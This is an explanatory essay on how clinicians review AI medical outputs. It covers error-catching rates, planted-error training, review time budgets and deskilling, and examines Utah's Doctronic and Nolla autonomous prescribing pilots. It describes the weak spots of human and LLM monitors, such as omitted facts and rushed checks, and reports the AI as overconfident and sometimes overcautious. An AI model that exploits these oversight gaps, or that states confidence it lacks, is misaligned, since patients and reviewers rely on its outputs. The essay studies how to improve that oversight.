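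Liu and colleagues report that LLMs express high confidence whether or not they are right, so that confidence is a poor guide for reviewers. The warning display that raised physicians' scores in the follow-up to the Pakistani trial is encouraging, but it can't flag a sentence that a summary leaves out.

There appears to be no trial of whether doctors catch more errors when a summary links each statement to its source. To help doctors catch omissions as well as invented facts, the software would also have to list passages in the record that the summary leaves out. A full list would be far too long, but one limited to drug reactions, abnormal scans and unfinished follow-up might be short enough to read, and would have included the old letter about penicillin.

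Only the Pakistani trial has directly tested whether training protects clinicians from wrong AI advice. Its physicians had all taken a course on AI, but planted errors still lowered their scores. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have helped somewhat.

Practice on errors may work better than lectures about them. Airport security already uses this method. Software inserts fake weapons into X-rays of real bags and immediately tells screeners whether they caught them. In laboratory searches of simulated baggage, Wolfe and colleagues (2007) found that short bursts of practice with many targets and immediate feedback made people less likely to miss rare ones. A hospital could plant two known errors in every hundred drafts, immediately tell doctors about any they missed, and keep the faulty drafts out of the record. The hospital would also learn what share of the planted errors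 its doctors catch, a figure almost no hospital has now.

### Second readers and automated checks

If one doctor misses two-thirds of errors, two doctors working independently would both miss 44% of them (two-thirds of two-thirds). In practice the gain would be smaller, because some errors are hard for everyone to spot. In the message experiment, each planted error got past most of the doctors. A second reader also doubles the labour, unless the hospital reserves one for the cases that need it. The large Swedish mammography trial found more cancers with less reading by using software to send most women's scans to one radiologist and the riskiest to two.

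Software can also check the clinician. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied 39,849 visits at 15 Penda Health clinics in Nairobi. Some of the clinicians had an LLM that read their notes during the visit and showed a green, yellow or red signal, interrupting them only for red. Independent physicians who rated a sample of visits found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool. OpenAI, whose model the clinics used, co-wrote the study, and the difference in how patients felt afterwards could be due to chance. Still, the visits were real, and the result is better than any in this section for a person checking AI.

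The clinician in Nairobi has already examined the patient and formed a plan, so they can weigh a wrong alert against that plan. The alert can still waste time or lead them to abandon a good decision.

Automated checks on AI-written text are less reassuring. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, the paper by Fox's group, describes their main weakness. A checking model can compare each line of a summary with the record, but it has more trouble noticing what the summary leaves out.

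### The time it takes

A doctor who receives 100 AI outputs a day, such as draft replies, summaries and suggested prescriptions, would need 3 hours 20 minutes to check them at two minutes each, or about 33 minutes at 20 seconds each. A person who reads 240 words a minute can read 80 words in 20 seconds. That is enough for a short message but not for a discharge summary, and it leaves no time to open a source.

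The table compares four ways of reviewing the 100 outputs if five are wrong. The catch rates are assumptions. The 50% for a two-minute check is probably too high, because the three clinicians who found half the omissions in AI summaries took 11.4 minutes per review.

| Review plan | Clinician time | Assumed catch rate | Errors caught | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 100, two minutes each | 3 h 20 min | 50% | 2.5 | 2.5 |
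| All 100, 20 seconds each | 33 min | 20% | 1 | 4 |
| Riskiest 20, five minutes each | 1 h 40 min | 70% of the three errors among them | 2.1 | 2.9 |
| Random 10, two minutes each | 20 min | 50% of the half an error expected among them | 0.25 | 4.75 |

On these figures, lengthening each review from 20 seconds to two minutes takes an extra 2 hours 47 minutes in total and catches one and a half more errors, or nearly two hours of a doctor's time per error. That time is worth spending to catch a missing penicillin allergy, but not to catch a clumsy sentence.

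The risk-based plan catches almost as many errors as the full one in half the time, but only if the sorting puts three of the five errors into the high-risk pile of 20. A summary that omits an allergy looks simpler than one that includes it, so sorting by the summary's text would put it in the wrong pile. It makes more sense to sort by what the output will lead to, so that a new antibiotic always goes in the high-risk pile, even if the record looks simple. The doctor would then use some of the five minutes to ask about allergies.

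The random sample protects very few patients, but it is useful for measuring the error rate. Over 20 working days, it would include 200 outputs and about ten errors.

Hospitals also have to weigh the time spent on review against the time the tool saves. If a doctor takes three minutes to write a reply and two to check a draft, using 100 drafts saves 1 hour 40 minutes. If checking takes 20 seconds, it saves 4 hours 27 minutes. The pressure to review quickly is therefore strongest where managers have already counted the savings. Not every tool saves time. In the Madrid simulation, Cusacovich and colleagues found that consultations took 10.7% longer with the diagnostic assistant, about one extra minute in a ten-minute appointment.

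### Loss of skill

Review also depends on clinicians keeping the skill to do the task themselves. The main evidence is the colonoscopy study by Budzyń and colleagues (2025), which covered 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. It compared 1,443 examinations done without AI in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced the software. Once the doctors had begun using AI routinely, they found precancerous growths in 60 fewer patients per 1,000 when working without it.

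Sánchez, who searched four databases up to August 2026, bases the case for lost diagnostic skill on this one study and treats it as a signal that needs confirming. The study doesn't show how large the loss is elsewhere or whether it lasts. Nobody has reported whether the doctors regained their skill after a period without the software.

Even if the loss of skill is real, patients may still be better off while the software is running. Sánchez cites two randomized trials in which it raised detection by 14 and 9 percentage points. The lost skill matters when the software is down, when the doctor moves to a clinic without it, or when it misses a growth the doctor would once have found.

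Airlines have faced the same problem. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged them to have pilots fly by hand when conditions allowed, because it worried that autopilots were eroding manual skills. A hospital could likewise schedule some sessions without AI. But if the software really adds 9 to 14 percentage points to the detection rate, doing 100 colonoscopies without it would mean missing growths in 9 to 14 more patients. Practice on recorded cases would not put patients at risk, though it may not exercise the same skill.

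Liu and colleagues describe a different risk for trainees, "never-skilling", in which a resident who has always had the software's answer may never learn to manage without it. Their example is a student who asks an LLM for the possible causes of sudden breathlessness and so never learns to tell a heart problem from a lung problem. Nobody has yet followed such trainees long enough to measure the effect, but a hospital can't expect a doctor who never learned to read a scan unaided to catch the software's mistakes.

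### Blame without control

Critics' more basic objection to clinician review is that the reviewer may be there mainly to take the blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who absorbs the blame when an automated system fails, which protects the technology and its makers much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver in a crash. One of her cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after the autopilot disconnected and the pilots, who had little practice at flying by hand at high altitude, lost control.

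Lawton and colleagues (2024) make a similar argument about medicine in *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence*. They argue that when AI recommends and the clinician accepts or rejects, as is usual, the clinician becomes only a sense check on something they can't properly examine. They would prefer AI to supply information and leave the recommendation to the clinician and patient. The UK's National Commission later used the phrase "liability sinks".

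In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), the law professors Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price object that lawmakers add a person to an automated process without saying what the person is for. California's AB 1979, for example, protects the clinician's ability to exercise judgement without saying what the judgement should achieve. The person might be there to correct errors, explain the decision, treat the patient with dignity, slow things down, or be answerable. Each job needs different conditions. A doctor who is there to catch errors needs time and evidence, while one who is there to be answerable needs real power over the result.

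Supporters of clinician review reply that someone has to answer for each decision, and that a licensed clinician is the only person involved whom the patient can question and a board can discipline. Without that person, responsibility could be split among a developer, a hospital and a software supplier, each blaming the others. An injured patient might be left with only a product claim, which is usually harder to win than a negligence claim. To address the crumple zone problem, supporters would keep the clinician but give clinicians more control and make companies more liable.

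That is a good answer to Elish, and she and the other critics would accept much of it. But it doesn't help a doctor with 20 seconds per output. Azra Bihorac, a physician who writes Nonalgorithmic, points out that a law can leave judgement with the clinician without settling what happens when using it means resisting a system the hospital has bought. Holding someone responsible improves care only if they could have acted differently.

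A more radical criticism is that clinician review can make results worse. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* presents the argument that clinicians reject correct outputs that contradict their first impression and accept wrong ones that confirm it, so a reviewer adds errors when the software is more accurate. Supporters' best reply is that comparisons of clinicians and software mostly use written cases, which contain all the relevant facts. In a clinic, somebody first has to notice that the patient is pale or ask about a drug reaction.

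### Dropping the review within narrow limits

The case for autonomy is strongest for tasks that barely need that sort of noticing. Sánchez describes a trial in 900 people with diabetes of software that reads retinal photographs for diabetic eye disease, with no specialist checking its result at the time. The software detected 87.2% of cases and correctly cleared 90.7% of people without the disease. The FDA authorised it in 2018.

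If 200 of 1,000 people screened had the disease, the software would find 174, miss 26, and refer 74 healthy people for an unnecessary eye examination. A clinic can decide whether that is acceptable because the task has a known right answer and the software's errors were measured before it was sold. Many of these patients would otherwise get no eye examination. An autonomous system has no reviewer to take the blame for its failures, and the American Medical Association's policy is that the developer should accept liability for them.

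Prescription renewal also looks routine, but it is more open-ended because the patient's condition may have changed in ways that no photograph or form records.

### Utah's AI prescription renewals

Utah launched the first US test of autonomous renewals in January 2026 with Doctronic, which runs an AI health assistant and a telehealth service. A 2024 state law lets Utah's AI office temporarily suspend enforcement of particular rules so that companies can test products. The terms of the Doctronic test are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026).

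Doctronic is allowed to renew existing prescriptions for 30, 60 or 90 days. It can't start a drug, change a dose or handle controlled substances. The original list of renewable drugs had 192 entries, including contraceptives, antidepressants, blood pressure tablets and the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban. The patient proves their identity and photographs the label or bottle, and the software checks the prescription against a national pharmacy database. It then asks about side effects, other medicines, recent illness, laboratory tests and allergies. Complicated cases go to a doctor, and patients and pharmacists can ask for a doctor at any point. A second LLM reviews every conversation.

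A newer Utah pilot, which lets the company Nolla Health prescribe acne treatments, reduces clinician review in stages. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) and HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) describe the terms.

| | Doctronic | Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|
| What the AI may do | Renew existing prescriptions for listed drugs | Issue first and repeat prescriptions for eight acne medicines applied to the skin |
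| Doctors review before the pharmacy receives it | First 250 patients | First 100 patients |
| Doctors review every case afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Next 400 patients |
| After that | 5–10% of renewals each month | At least 10% of prescriptions each month |
| Condition for moving on | Agreement rates and other measures, with no pass mark in the agreement | 95% agreement with doctors, and no missed case that should have gone straight to one |

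Under the agreement, each renewal still carries a prescriber's name. But the state makes an unusual promise not to take licensing action against a clinician who relies on the AI and whose only role in the renewal is to be that named prescriber. This comes close to officially admitting that the name no longer means a clinician reviewed the renewal. The promise protects the clinician's licence but doesn't stop a patient from suing, and the agreement preserves every legal remedy against the company. Even so, Michelle Mello, a Stanford law professor who assessed the pilot in *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), finds the contract unclear on Doctronic's accountability for injuries, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*.

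In a letter of April 20, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement only after the fact, and 11 of its 14 members asked the state to suspend the pilot. The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce replied in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that a doctor was still approving every renewal, so the pilot already met the standard of care. That answers the objection for the pilot's first stage, but not for the later stages that worried the board.

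The board's chair, Alan Smith, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (*Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, 2026) that patients' histories have often changed after six months, and gave the example of someone on a blood thinner who develops a stomach ulcer. Public Citizen's *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) likewise argues that renewals need individual judgement about overdue tests, side effects and new drugs. The state has since removed at least two drugs from the list, including one for irregular heartbeats.

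Doctronic's best reply is that doctors often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient, while its software asks a full set of questions every time. Patients who run out of tablets because they can't get an appointment are also harmed. Adam Meier of the Cicero Institute, a think tank that promotes licensing AI services, attributes the opposition mainly to health workers' economic fears. That may be true of some opponents, but it doesn't address Smith's example.

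### The first five months

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports the results the state published in May. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the doctor wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, and a second doctor reviewed the case. At least one doctor considered renewal appropriate in 97% of the cases where the AI recommended it. The AI passed the remaining 28% of cases to a doctor, who thought it was too cautious in 31% of them.

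That makes 720 recommended renewals per 1,000 requests. The first doctor would have held back about 65 of them, and about 22 would have had neither doctor's approval. If Doctronic were already at its final stage, in which doctors review a 10% sample, they would look at about two of those 22, after the patients had the drugs. Most of the 65 renewals may have been harmless, since doctors also disagree with each other.

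The 97% agreement rate is biased upward because the second doctor saw only the cases the first had doubts about, and so could raise the rate but never lower it. If the second doctor had also reviewed the approvals, they would presumably have questioned some. Doctronic's own doctors did the reviews, although the state has begun an independent one. Doctronic would fail Nolla's 95% standard on the first doctor's verdicts alone but pass it on the combined verdicts.

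The reviewing doctors also judged each case on the information the AI had gathered. If the patient didn't mention the ulcer, the doctor was no more likely than the software to learn about it. This is the same problem as the missing allergy, and high agreement between the doctors and the AI can't rule it out. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considers whether the pilot should require access to the patient's existing health record, which is the obvious remedy.

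The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status page from about three months in, records no serious incidents. It rates the disagreements between software and doctors as minor-to-moderate risk at worst. Outside testers found weaknesses that someone trying to trick the system could exploit, and the office did not yet have robust evidence that patients benefited. Because doctors approved every renewal, the lack of serious incidents is weak evidence of what the software would do alone.

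In July Doctronic expected to move soon to fully automated renewals, but Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026) reported in October that doctors still had to approve every one. The FDA has not authorised any AI chatbot, and Doctronic's executives would not tell the Inquirer whether they had asked for permission.

Even the full plan would leave rare harms undetected. The first two stages cover 1,250 patients. If none of them suffered serious harm, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 400 (the usual statistical rule is to divide three by the number of patients). Agreement with doctors is also the wrong measure if doctors' own renewals are often careless. The state could learn more by randomly assigning requests to the AI or to an ordinary clinic, then counting the patients in each group who ran out of medicine, missed a blood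 test or were hospitalized.
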